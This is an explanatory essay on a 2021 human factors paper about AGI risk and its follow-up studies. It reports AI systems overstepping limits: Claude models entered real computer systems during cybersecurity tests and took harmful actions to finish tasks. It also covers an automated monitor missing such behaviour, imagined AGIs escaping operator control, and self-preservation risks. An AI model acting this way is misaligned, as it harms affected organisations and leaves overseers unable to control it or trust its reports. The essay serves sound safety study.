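# Salmon, Carden and Hancock's 2021 paper on human factors and the risks of artificial general intelligence

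## The authors, their discipline and the gap they saw

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) studies how people interact with the other parts of a system, and designs systems for safety, performance and wellbeing. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) argued that HFE has a crucial role in managing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, including tasks it was not designed for. With no such system to study, they used Prometheus, the fictional AGI in the opening story of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), and considered what fifteen categories of HFE method could contribute to its design. They concluded that every category could contribute, that some methods would need extending first, and that the work should begin at once. This account of their argument is based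 on the paper's abstract and their later restatements.

### What the discipline does

Some kitchen hobs have four burners in a square and four knobs in a row along the front. Nothing in the row shows which knob belongs to which burner, so people turn on the wrong one and occasionally set a tea towel on fire. An ergonomist would rather arrange the knobs in the same square as the burners, so that the mistake is hard to make, than print a warning asking cooks to concentrate.

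The International Ergonomics Association adopted a definition of human factors and ergonomics (HFE) in 2000. As *What is Ergonomics?* by HFESA, the Australian professional society, explains, HFE is both a science of the interactions between humans and the other elements of a system and a profession that applies this science to design. It aims to support human wellbeing and the performance of the whole system. Salmon and his co-authors argue that HFE has a role in AGI because human wellbeing is one of its aims.

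The field has three usual branches. Physical ergonomics deals with the body, such as whether the cook has to reach across a lit burner to turn the knobs. Cognitive ergonomics deals with perception, memory and decisions, so it covers the confusion over the knobs. *Ergonomics and human factors* (2015) calls the third branch by its traditional name, organizational ergonomics. Salmon, Carden and Hancock work mostly in a wider version of this branch, which they and others call systems HFE. For the hob, that means looking at the manufacturer that saved money with a straight row of knobs, the standard that permitted it, the landlord who bought the cheapest model and the missing smoke alarm. According to *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, researchers have increasingly taken this approach to complex problems since the turn of the century. They model how a system is put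 together and how it behaves, then look for where a change would make the most difference.

Two terms from this branch recur throughout the AGI work. A sociotechnical system is people, technology, organisations and rules working together, and its results come from their interactions and not from any one part. A risk control, or "control", is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The rearranged knobs, the smoke alarm and a law that makes landlords fit one are all controls. In most writing about AI, "control" means people keeping power over the machine, but to an ergonomist that is only one of the things a control might achieve.

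### Narrow and general AI

The authors distinguish artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) from artificial general intelligence (AGI). An ANI system performs one specific task or kind of task, and in early 2019 their examples were AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's Go-playing program), Tesla's self-driving cars and IBM's Watson. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, the University of the Sunshine Coast's web page for the research project that grew up around the paper, gives the fullest description of AGI. It describes a system that can perform all the intellectual tasks that humans can, and can also learn, solve problems, adapt, improve itself and take on work outside its original design.

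The same description gives an AGI its own thoughts, worries and feelings. This fits poorly with the authors' statement elsewhere that an AGI would need neither consciousness nor emotions to do harm, and their case for new controls doesn't depend on an AGI having an inner life. The group also sets the bar for AGI higher in some places than in others. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), a review that Salmon co-wrote, introduced AGI as AI expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, and a few pages later used the term for anything at human level or above. The difference matters a great deal when deciding which precautions would work, because existing institutions have at least some practice in supervising a system about as able as a competent engineer.

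### The authors and the road to publication

Salmon, Carden and Hancock all came to AGI from outside computer science. Salmon is a professor of human factors who directs a research centre on sociotechnical systems at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland. He has spent more than twenty years on applied problems in fields including road and rail safety, aviation, defence, healthcare and outdoor recreation. Carden, who was at the same university when the paper came out, completed a doctorate in 2019 on designing regulation with Cognitive Work Analysis, a family of methods that map a system's purpose and the limits on the work done in it. Hancock, at the University of Central Florida, has long studied human performance and automation. In *Are humans still necessary?*, he questioned the habit of putting people at the centre of every story, given what automated and autonomous systems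 now do.

Salmon, Hancock and Carden first put their argument to the public on 25 January 2019 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. In *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2019), they observed that many controls on human behaviour work because people are conscious, have emotions and apply moral values. An AGI could cause harm without any of these, so they concluded that current forms of control would not be enough. They expected the harm to come from systems pursuing reasonable goals by appalling means, rather than from malice. In one of their examples, an AGI given the job of preventing HIV kills everyone who carries the virus.

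Salmon, Carden and Hancock thought their discipline could offer a way to work on controls before any AGI exists. An analyst would model a system's existing controls and how an AGI would probably behave within it, then look for hazards. The analyst would then design new controls where needed and rerun the model to see whether the hazards had gone. Ergonomists routinely do this kind of analysis for level crossings and hospital wards. Modelling the AGI's behaviour is the difficult step because there is no AGI to observe yet, whereas an analyst can watch the drivers at a level crossing.

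Salmon and colleagues said in the same article that such research was under way, but that there was far too little of it and too few disciplines were taking part. The 2021 paper developed this complaint. In November 2019 its three authors presented the argument to their own profession in a ten-page paper at the Australian society's annual conference in Canberra (2019, in *Humanising non-human systems*). They submitted the journal version in March 2020, and the journal accepted it that November and published it in the March 2021 issue.

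The Australian Research Council approved funding for the research, a project on managing the risks of AGI, on 19 December 2019, about three months before the authors sent their paper to the journal. UniSC's *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows*, a news item from that month, put Salmon's award at A$460,522 over three years. The official grant record, the Australian Research Council's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), gives A$506,574.20. The second figure is exactly ten per cent higher, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so the two almost certainly describe the same sum. The grant ran from 16 December 2020 to 15 December 2023. According to the university's page, the project aimed to design and test controls and to give researchers and practitioners guidelines for implementing them. The authors had already sorted those controls into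 three kinds, for the people who build an AGI, for the AGI itself and for the world around it.

The authors' urgency rested partly on forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In January 2019 they reported estimates ranging from 2029 to the end of the century, and called the next decade or so a critical period. The project page claimed a consensus that AGI would arrive by 2050, but this overstated the agreement. McLean and colleagues, working under the same grant, noted much scepticism among experts about whether it would ever arrive. In late 2026 the leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The phrase "one specific task" therefore no longer describes the most advanced AI, whether or not those systems amount to AGI.

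### How neglected was the subject?

Salmon and colleagues justified their paper by saying there had been "little examination" of how human factors and ergonomics (HFE) could influence the development of AGI. The obvious place to check this claim is the systematic review by McLean and colleagues, published in August 2021. A systematic review searches the literature using explicit rules that another team could repeat. The reviewers had a broader question than Salmon and colleagues, however. They wanted to know what risks researchers in any discipline had associated with AGI in peer-reviewed journals.

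The reviewers searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database on 26 August 2020. They paired terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" and "technological singularity" with words such as "risk", "safety" and "threat", and kept only articles in English. The search returned 136 records, of which 39 were duplicates. They excluded 80 of the remaining 97 after reading the titles and abstracts, and six more after reading the other 17 in full. They then found 18 more candidates in the bibliographies of the articles they had kept and accepted five, which brought the total to 16 articles.

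Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions, on topics such as how to confine an AGI, whether a machine could reason morally and how a race to build the first AGI would affect safety. Five used some kind of model. Barrett and Baum drew fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Naudé and Dimitri modelled the race for AGI as a contest in which every competitor spends resources but only the winner is rewarded. Two more articles tested existing rules against AGI and found them inadequate. One examined ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, and the other examined the legal powers of the United Nations. The last article reported a survey of how people thought AGI would affect twelve professions, self-driving vehicles and smart homes.

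Only three of the 16 specified what the AGI would do, and one of those entries was simply "malicious AI", which describes a motive more than a job. McLean and colleagues, reasoning as ergonomists, considered this a serious weakness. Most formal methods of risk assessment need at least some description of the tasks and goals involved, and the newer ones also need a description of the surrounding system. The criticism is fair, and it helps to explain why Salmon, Carden and Hancock used Prometheus, a fictional AGI that has goals and tasks.

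The count of 16, however, omits much of the research on AI safety, because the reviewers excluded conference papers, preprints on arXiv (the server where researchers post work before or instead of journal publication), books, reviews and editorials. They also excluded articles that dealt only with an AGI's algorithms, engineering or architecture. McLean and colleagues acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. To indicate how much lay outside their search, they noted that Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of catastrophic AGI risk had 314 references, fewer than a third of them to peer-reviewed journal articles. The reviewers' rules would also have excluded Salmon, Carden and Hancock's 2019 conference paper.

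They cared about journals in particular because governments and international bodies rely on peer-reviewed work, so policymakers might not take a danger seriously if most of the writing on it is in books and on websites. That may well be right, but it concerns who would listen to the research, not how much of it exists. A 2017 survey by Baum, which the reviewers cite, is better evidence of neglect. He found 45 active projects to develop AGI, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and most had no identifiable engagement with safety.

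Salmon is one of the review's six authors, and the same Australian Research Council grant paid for it, so it is not an independent check either. This matters little for the figures, because the search terms are published and anyone can rerun the search. It matters more for the reviewers' conclusion that there is a "critical need" for more research of broadly the kind their own group does.

The 2021 paper looks right that hardly anyone had asked what HFE could do about AGI. Two of the 16 articles in the review used techniques that ergonomists also use, the questionnaire and the fault tree, but judging by the topics and methods the reviewers recorded, none was about what HFE could contribute. When the three authors and seven others returned to the question two years later, they still found plenty of HFE work on AI but very little on AGI. The review also supports the broader impression that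 scarcely anyone was studying the dangers of AGI, but only for journals as of the summer of 2020.

One of its smaller findings is closer to the main argument of the 2021 paper. Sotala and Yampolskiy had sorted responses to AGI risk into those that act on society, such as regulation, those that confine the AGI from outside, and those that design it to have safe motivations. Among the 16 articles, only Barrett and Baum's fault trees covered all three.

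## AGI as part of a sociotechnical system, and the controls it would need

Salmon, Carden and Hancock also want one approach to cover society, confinement and the machine's own motives. They treat an AGI as one part of a sociotechnical system, so a designer might prevent harm through a law, a test procedure or a rule inside the machine. To explore this, they used Max Tegmark's fictional account of an AGI and the world around it.

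### The Prometheus story

*AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reprints most of Tegmark's story with annotations. The story begins inside a company that sells narrow AI, where a group called the Omega Team is secretly close to building general AI. The Omegas expect governments to shut them down or steal their code if word gets out, but they continue because they think someone less idealistic will otherwise build it first. Their machine, Prometheus, is worse than people at many things, but they have made it very good at programming AI systems so that it can improve itself.

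The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, on computers with no internet connection but with a copy of much of the web. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall its tenth version is good enough to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs such as transcribing recordings. The Omegas have opened thousands of accounts there under invented names, and they soon make about a million dollars a day, the most they can take without attracting attention. A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the others out of making computer games, which look like the obvious next product, because the games would have to run on customers' own machines and Prometheus might use them to break out.

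The Omegas sell animated films, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months, and hide the films' origin behind shell companies and hired spokespeople. They pass Prometheus's research reports to human scientists, who think colleagues at other sites wrote them, and within two years they have better computer hardware than has ever existed. They set up news channels, win the public's trust and donate generously to local politicians. Eventually a humanitarian alliance they control does most of what governments used to do, and a single power runs the planet. Tegmark ends by asking what the Omegas plan to do with it.

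The story suited a group of ergonomists because Prometheus affects the world only through people: a team, a company, a marketplace, scientists, viewers and voters. The Omegas run its task programs inside a sealed simulated computer and wipe the memory after every job, and it never escapes in this opening story. The failures all happen outside that computer. Nobody at the marketplace notices that thousands of its workers don't exist, and nobody traces who owns the companies.

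One outside control does have some effect, though nobody wrote it with an AGI in mind. The Omegas consider making their fortune on the stock market but drop the idea, partly because new rules on derivatives, which followed a crash the year before, have limited their options. The rules cost them little, since there is plenty of other money to make.

### The argument

In their 2019 article in The Conversation, the authors credited Tegmark with their starting point, that an AGI could do harm without malice. They did not set out their case as a list of premises, but it comes to this:

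1. An AGI can do great harm by competently pursuing the goal that someone gave it.
2. Such harm emerges from the AGI's interaction with people, organisations and rules.
3. Controls that people design after AGI arrives will come too late.
4. The design of the whole system, machine and surroundings together, must therefore start now.

Salmon, Carden and Hancock support the claim about competence with examples of AGIs that cause harm by doing what someone asked, and doing it well. Besides the AGI assigned to prevent HIV, they imagine a military drone that wipes out a whole community to be certain of hitting its target, and an environmental AGI that stops climate change by removing the people who cause it.

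An emergent risk arises from the interaction of parts that may each be working as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that other safety-critical industries have long recognised such risks. It discusses AI agents that write code and manage infrastructure inside companies. The system to study there includes the developers who instruct and oversee the agents as well as the model.

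The paper's drone example is a poor illustration of harm emerging from a whole system. A critic could say that the drone simply has a bad goal, which is a fault in one component. Salmon, Carden and Hancock could reasonably reply that somebody chose the goal, somebody else armed the drone, and no officer had to approve its decision before it used its weapons. But that shows only that the harm could have been prevented at several points, not that it had more than one source.

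Salmon, Carden and Hancock saw the need for controls as urgent because they thought an AGI could improve exponentially and far surpass its creators. They suggested that a policy of playing catch-up could contribute to human extinction.

### Three kinds of control

Salmon, Carden and Hancock wanted three sets of controls, which they listed in a 2019 article and which UniSC's project page repeats almost word for word. The abstract of their 2021 paper does not mention these controls, so this report attributes them to the article and the project page.

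Controls on developers should ensure that any AGI they build is safe. Salmon, Carden and Hancock gave no examples in 2019, and a year later they mentioned only regulation. A current example appears in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access like an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic made this commitment itself, and also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Neither the commitment nor the accord is quite the regulation that Salmon and his colleagues had in mind.

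Controls inside the AGI include "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. Controls in the surrounding system include regulation, codes of practice, standard operating procedures, monitoring and infrastructure.

Salmon, Carden and Hancock sort controls by what they act on, so regulation and operating procedures each appear in two places. For example, a law acts on the developer if it makes a company test its AGI, and on the AGI's surroundings if it forbids armies to let any machine fire without an officer's order.

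### SantaNet

In a December 2020 article in The Conversation, Salmon, Carden and three colleagues worked through the example of SantaNet, an AGI whose goal is to deliver presents to all the world's deserving children in one night. The example is a joke, but it covers far more hazards than anything in the 2019 article.

SantaNet might start by secretly watching children all year to find out who has been good. With about two billion children under 14 to consider, it would also have a reason to shorten the list, perhaps by raising the standard for "good" or tempting children to misbehave. It might use up the Earth's resources making toys and mine enormous quantities of coal for the children who weren't good, and criminals might hack it.

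Salmon, Carden and Hancock listed their three kinds of control at the end of the article without matching them to these hazards. All three might apply to the shrinking list. Before release, a regulator could make the developers test whether SantaNet disqualifies more children as its workload grows. Inside SantaNet, a decision rule could fix the definition of "good" and forbid any attempt to influence the children it is judging. Outside it, privacy law could ban the surveillance, and parents could appeal to a human if their child was given coal.

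The delivery drones are a harder case. An aviation authority can refuse them permission to fly, which is a sensible control in the surrounding system. But Salmon, Carden and Hancock ask how SantaNet would respond to a refusal when it has to deliver everything by sunrise. If nothing in SantaNet ranks the law above the deadline, the refusal could start a confrontation even though both SantaNet and air traffic control are working as designed.

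This illustrates emergent risk much better than the drone that destroys a community, and it is a good reason to design the controls together. The paper's other strong example is SantaNet interacting with AGIs that work on climate change and food security. The systems might come into conflict, or they might cooperate and conclude that they can reach their goals only if there are far fewer people.

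### How this differs from value alignment

Value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values, is one of the controls inside the AGI. These controls also include operating procedures, which can limit a machine whatever its values are. Salmon, Carden and Hancock claimed in 2019 that human factors models of cognition and decision-making could help give AGIs humanistic values, but they did not explain how.

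The argument for controls besides alignment is that alignment might fail. In the HIV example, an AGI that cared about patients would not kill them, so no law would have to stop it. If alignment failed, a hospital that never lets one system both choose a treatment and give it would still have some protection.

Prometheus is a stronger example, because in the opening story it appears to do exactly what its makers want, and as a result a handful of people in one company take over the world. An alignment researcher might fairly answer that "human values" never meant the Omegas' values. But somebody would still have to decide whose values count and make the developers respect that decision, which no property of the machine can do.

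### Is it too late afterwards?

Salmon, Carden and Hancock wrote as though AGI would arrive all at once, as Prometheus does in a weekend. General-purpose AI has instead developed gradually, and its developers have had accidents to learn from. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published a long analysis of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

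An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target. A configuration error left the tests connected to the real internet. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it was allowed to interact with.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had also left certain exercises out of the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, including some that reward a model for accepting that it cannot legitimately finish a task. Staff had found the version without them much more usable, but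 Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The open connection was plainly an error, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so these were not emergent risks in the strict sense. The incidents still support Salmon, Carden and Hancock's advice to look at the whole system. An investigator would have needed to examine the models' behaviour, the false briefing and the training decision as well as the configuration.

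Anthropic then changed several parts of that system at once. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to check that each task has a solution. It added monitors that can stop a run, and it has since expanded the training that teaches models when to give up. Together, these changes affect the developers, the models and their surroundings, although Anthropic does not use Salmon, Carden and Hancock's scheme.

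One of the changes resembles standard ergonomics advice. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense if somebody misconfigures the test and the statement becomes false.

When Anthropic recreated this kind of test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still a lot. The company is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

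A good deal of luck was also involved. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. In another, the model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on. Testing before release had not revealed that the problem was this severe. Anthropic calls the incidents "warning shots" and expects misaligned systems to be capable of worse as they improve.

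Salmon, Carden and Hancock's claim that controls designed afterwards would come too late therefore looks wrong as a general rule. It holds for accidents that nobody notices in time or that nobody can undo, which are reason enough to begin the design work early. All accidents would be of that kind only if an AGI improved about as fast as Prometheus.

### What if the AGI can outwit everyone?

An AGI that did improve that fast would pose a different problem for the paper's argument. Many rules and institutions surround the Omegas, but Prometheus helps them get past the ones that matter, even advising them on whom to bribe. If an AGI can out-think everyone whose job is to restrain it, hiring more such people may achieve little. The SantaNet article partly concedes this when it says that a confrontation between parents and a superintelligent system could have only one outcome. Hancock and Read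 later raised similar doubts.

This doubt is most damaging to controls that depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. It applies less to physical limits. The Omegas' server room had no internet connection, and Prometheus could not create one however intelligent it was, but the Omegas lost much of the benefit by acting on whatever it wrote. If a control inside the AGI works, supervisors don't need to outwit the system, because it isn't trying to get around them. Nobody yet knows whether such a control can be built for a very capable system.

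The 2026 incidents include a small example of a supervisor failing. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors, itself an AI model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning treated everything as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the flag rate rose to about 50 per cent. The company found no evidence that the model had been trying to evade oversight. The researchers changed only what the monitor could see, as an ergonomist might do for a human operator. Improvements like this could help people supervise an AI somewhat more capable than they are, but they would probably not control a real Prometheus for long.

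Controls on developers are the most likely to work against a machine like Prometheus, because they can be applied before it is clever enough to resist. When the Omegas switched it on, it was still slightly worse than they were at programming AI systems. An inspector could have visited the day before without needing to outwit it, but only if they knew the project existed.

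## The fifteen categories of method, and later trials on imagined AGI systems

Ergonomists have many methods for working out what could go wrong in a workplace like the Omegas' office. In the central exercise of the 2021 paper, Salmon and colleagues sorted these methods into fifteen categories and judged that all of them could help in designing a system like Prometheus.

### Fifteen out of fifteen

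A category here is a group of methods that do roughly the same job. The paper's abstract gives the number of categories without naming them, but older catalogues show what such groups look like. *HF design methods review* (2003), a survey of methods for designing military command systems, has one group for predicting how long a task will take and another for predicting mental workload. The National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) includes participatory design, physical ergonomics and methods for dealing with fatigue. Even fatigue methods, which seem unlikely to apply to AGI, might be useful because the people monitoring it get tired.

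The finding that all fifteen categories of method "can contribute" is weak evidence of their usefulness. Salmon and colleagues gave a professional judgement about a fictional machine, without running the methods on anything and measuring what happened. Any method that deals with people can easily meet that standard, because every AGI will have people around it. The finding would also do little to help a development team with money for two methods decide which to use.

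Salmon, Carden and Hancock's admission that some methods need extending is more informative. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, which Salmon co-wrote, identifies two relevant weaknesses in the systems methods. There is too little evidence that they are reliable (that two teams would get the same answer) or valid (that the answer is right), and few of them can predict behaviour, which an analyst needs to do when the system does not exist yet.

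### How the systems methods work

Cognitive Work Analysis (CWA) starts from a system's purpose rather than its workers' current practices, which makes it attractive for a system that has no workers yet. In its first stage, Work Domain Analysis, analysts draw a five-level diagram called an abstraction hierarchy. From top to bottom, the levels are the system's purposes, the values by which people judge it, the functions it has to perform, what its equipment can do, and the equipment itself. Analysts can follow the lines between levels up from a speed camera to see why it is there (it measures speed, which supports enforcement, which should reduce deaths). They can also follow them down from a purpose to see how the system achieves it.

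In broken-nodes analysis, the analyst supposes that one item at a time in this diagram is missing or has failed, and follows the lines to see what else is affected. The items include values, so in a model of a military aircraft, an analyst can "break" the protection of civilians, just as they can break the radar, and ask what the aircraft would do if it pursued its mission without that value.

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) uses three networks. One shows the tasks and how they depend on each other, another shows the agents (people, organisations and machines) and who communicates with whom, and the third shows the information they use. Analysts then combine the networks to record which information has to pass along each link between tasks or agents. In broken-links analysis, they cut these links one at a time and write down what would happen if a particular piece of information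 never arrived.

Two other methods often appear beside these. The Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control, in which a controller, human or otherwise, issues commands, receives feedback and forms a picture of what is going on. In STAMP's hazard analysis, STPA, the analyst takes each command and considers what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For a traffic light, staying green too long is as much a hazard as never turning green. The analyst then looks for reasons the controller might make these errors, including a wrong picture of the junction.

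Net-HARMS, the networked hazard analysis and risk management system, begins with a task network like EAST's. Analysts list the ways each task could go wrong, then look for emergent risks by asking what new risks each failure would create in neighbouring tasks. *State of science*, a review of ideas about human error, concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems, which is the reasoning behind all these methods.

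### An AGI in charge of the roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, tried EAST and broken links on an imaginary AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They called it MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The state government owns MILTON, which controls autonomous vehicles, signs, cameras and other infrastructure. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. Some people still drive their own cars.

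The researchers designed this world in three online workshops, using Work Domain Analysis and an existing STAMP model of Australia's current road system. Six of the eight authors then spent two days together drawing the networks, which the other two reviewed. The networks contained five main tasks (divided into 37 sub-tasks), 33 agents (from cyclists and insurers to MILTON), and 41 kinds of information. One analyst broke the links, a second checked the work, and the rest of the team reviewed and revised it until they agreed.

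They found 363 risks. Many of them threaten more than one thing, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| What the risk affects | Links between tasks | Links between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Human control of MILTON | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
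| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **All risks** | **141** | **222** | **363** |

Most of these are ordinary problems. If MILTON doesn't send crash data to vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to design safer cars. If nobody gives MILTON the traffic status, it can't relieve congestion. McLean and colleagues point to a present-day version of the problem. Police often record crashes for legal purposes, so their records leave out much of what someone trying to prevent crashes would want to know. Those records are worth improving even if nobody builds MILTON.

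The number of risks means little because it depends on how finely the analysts divided the information. Splitting "road conditions" into ice, flooding and potholes, for example, would tend to produce three risks instead of one. The researchers attached no likelihoods or severities to the 363 entries, so the list cannot show whether the 21 risks to human control matter more than the 183 to road safety.

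### One broken link, worked through

One of those 21 concerns the link from "AGI system management" to "AGI system operations". MILTON's overseers do the first, which is the only one of the five main tasks under human monitoring. In the second, MILTON runs itself. Among other things, the link carries MILTON's objective functions, which formally state what it should try to achieve. The analyst removes the link, so MILTON never receives them. McLean and colleagues conclude that MILTON may then choose its own objective functions, and might remove itself from its operators' control to pursue them.

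Part of this is ordinary, useful engineering. For example, the overseers could change the objectives to put ambulances ahead of freight, and the change could get lost. A designer who anticipated this could make MILTON confirm every update and fall back on fixed signal timings whenever it had no valid objectives.

But the diagram doesn't show how a lost message would lead to a machine escaping its operators' control. A conventional traffic computer that received no objectives would stop or carry on with its old ones. The idea that MILTON would invent its own objectives and defend them comes from what the analysts already believed about AGI. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop sub-goals such as gathering resources and avoiding deactivation, because these help with almost any main goal. The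 thesis assumes the agent already has a main goal, so it fits a MILTON that has its old objectives and resists the update much better than one that never received any.

The links from MILTON to its human controllers make a better case. They carry information about its plans, behaviour, explanations, awareness of the situation and what the study calls its imagination, meaning its simulations of different courses of action. Without this information, the controllers cannot tell when to step in, whatever MILTON's goals are. McLean and colleagues therefore make it a design requirement that controllers can see what the AGI is aware of, as well as what it is doing. They do not explain how to find out what the AGI is aware of, which is the hard part.

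### Who talks to the cyclists?

McLean and colleagues concluded from the shape of the intact networks that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians. To influence them, it would have to go through phone apps, news media and social media, which all sit close to the centre of the network of agents. Personal apps scored highest on the standard measures of centrality, but the police came second on most of them, ahead of the media that McLean and colleagues emphasise.

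The researchers then imagined MILTON campaigning to get fallible human drivers off the road, lobbying governments, or persuading insurers to raise premiums. They also supposed that a more advanced MILTON might notice how many people the roads kill and recommend abolishing them. These are good stories about a system pursuing its goal competently, and a regulator could act on the first, for instance by forbidding a traffic authority's AI to run persuasion campaigns. However, the network shows only that the channel exists and is not evidence that MILTON would use it this way.

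McLean and colleagues write that their social network contains only links between MILTON and other agents, but the network they report has 546 links. With 33 agents, there could be at most 64 such links, even counting each direction separately. They probably mapped the links among all the agents and then broke only MILTON's. That would fit their acknowledgement that leaving out interactions between other agents kept them from finding further emergent risks. This is a substantial omission for a method whose main appeal is that it can identify such risks. For example, if a false rumour about a closed bridge spreads from social media to drivers and freight companies, MILTON may have a serious traffic problem even though none of its own links have failed.

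### An AGI in a combat aircraft

The same eight researchers also studied an AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), beginning with broken nodes alone. They found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performed poorly.

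Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, then added broken links and sorted the risks into five categories:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the system does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** it pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it.
- **Super-intelligence:** it becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** the name could cover a machine that dictates too much to people, or people who restrain it so tightly that it can't do its job.
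- **Enfeeblement:** in writing on AI risk, this usually means that people lose skills and independence by relying on machines.

The aircraft study is more useful than the road study in one respect, because it separates the risks that existing practice can handle from those it can't. The researchers think defence organisations' existing processes for designing and testing equipment could manage most of the performance risks. The other four categories would need new controls, of the three kinds the group proposed in 2019.

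They also claim that conventional safety management has never encountered or dealt with goal alignment and super-intelligence risks. This is plainly right about super-intelligence but goes too far on goal alignment, since safety specialists have worked for decades on organisations that neglect safety to meet a production target. The new element is that a piece of equipment might pursue the target, and might do so in ways that no manager chose.

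### What the analysts put in

In both trials, the analysts imagined the system under study and its behaviour. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the models or the risks, and say that no experts were available because nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads. But traffic engineers or people who build AI agents could have said which of the 363 risks looked wrong or which obvious ones were missing.

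A more serious difficulty is that the model included some of the conclusions from the start. When the team built the road networks, it drew on earlier writing about AGI, including its own 2021 review, which had listed escape from human control among the dangers. The 41 kinds of information include "threats from AGI". It is therefore not very surprising that an analysis of this model found an AGI escaping from human control. The studies can't confirm general worries about AGI, but they do show that a team of ergonomists can turn them into a specific list that a designer can argue with, which few people had done before.

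The broken-links method also has a weakness that matters for AI in particular. As used in the road study, it covers what happens when information fails to arrive, and is much less useful when the information arrives but is false. If MILTON sent its controllers a reassuring but invented plan, every link would still be intact. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access when they did. An analyst cutting links would have considered what the model does if nobody tells it about its network, which is a different accident. STPA is better suited to this case because it includes checking whether a controller has a mistaken picture of the world.

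### From imagined systems to real ones

People in AI governance independently proposed some of the same tools. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including STPA, and suggested how companies trying to build AGI could use them. They wrote for a different audience than Salmon and his colleagues, who mainly addressed ergonomists, but they too proposed methods without trying them out.

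Much of the later work is still at that stage. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, an ergonomics preprint, proposes CWA and STAMP for AGI and treats alignment as a problem of control at several levels, from the machine up to its regulators. *A framework of human factors methods* (2024) notes the lack of guidance for AI in defence and offers some. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (2025) argues for studying the emergent behaviour of people and machines early in development, using an AI assistant for military command as an example. The slides of *Operationalizing Meaningful Human Control in MUM-T* (2026) apply STAMP to air combat in which people and AI fight together, in order to find a "false green", apparently a risk assessment that wrongly gives the all-clear.

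*Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* concerns a more practical case, a swarm of robots under development for a public cloakroom. Engineers already had a ten-question checklist for such swarms, covering topics such as law, accountability, physical hazards and hacking. The swarm is far less advanced than an AGI, but its developers can eventually compare the predicted risks with how the robots behave in use, which no one can do for MILTON.

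The approach has also reached people who work on the most capable AI. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk, is by someone who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI institute in 2024. The essay starts from the principle that safety is a property of a system and that no disaster has a single root cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives system safety assessment its own heading, separate from the evaluation of AI systems and from loss-of-control risk.

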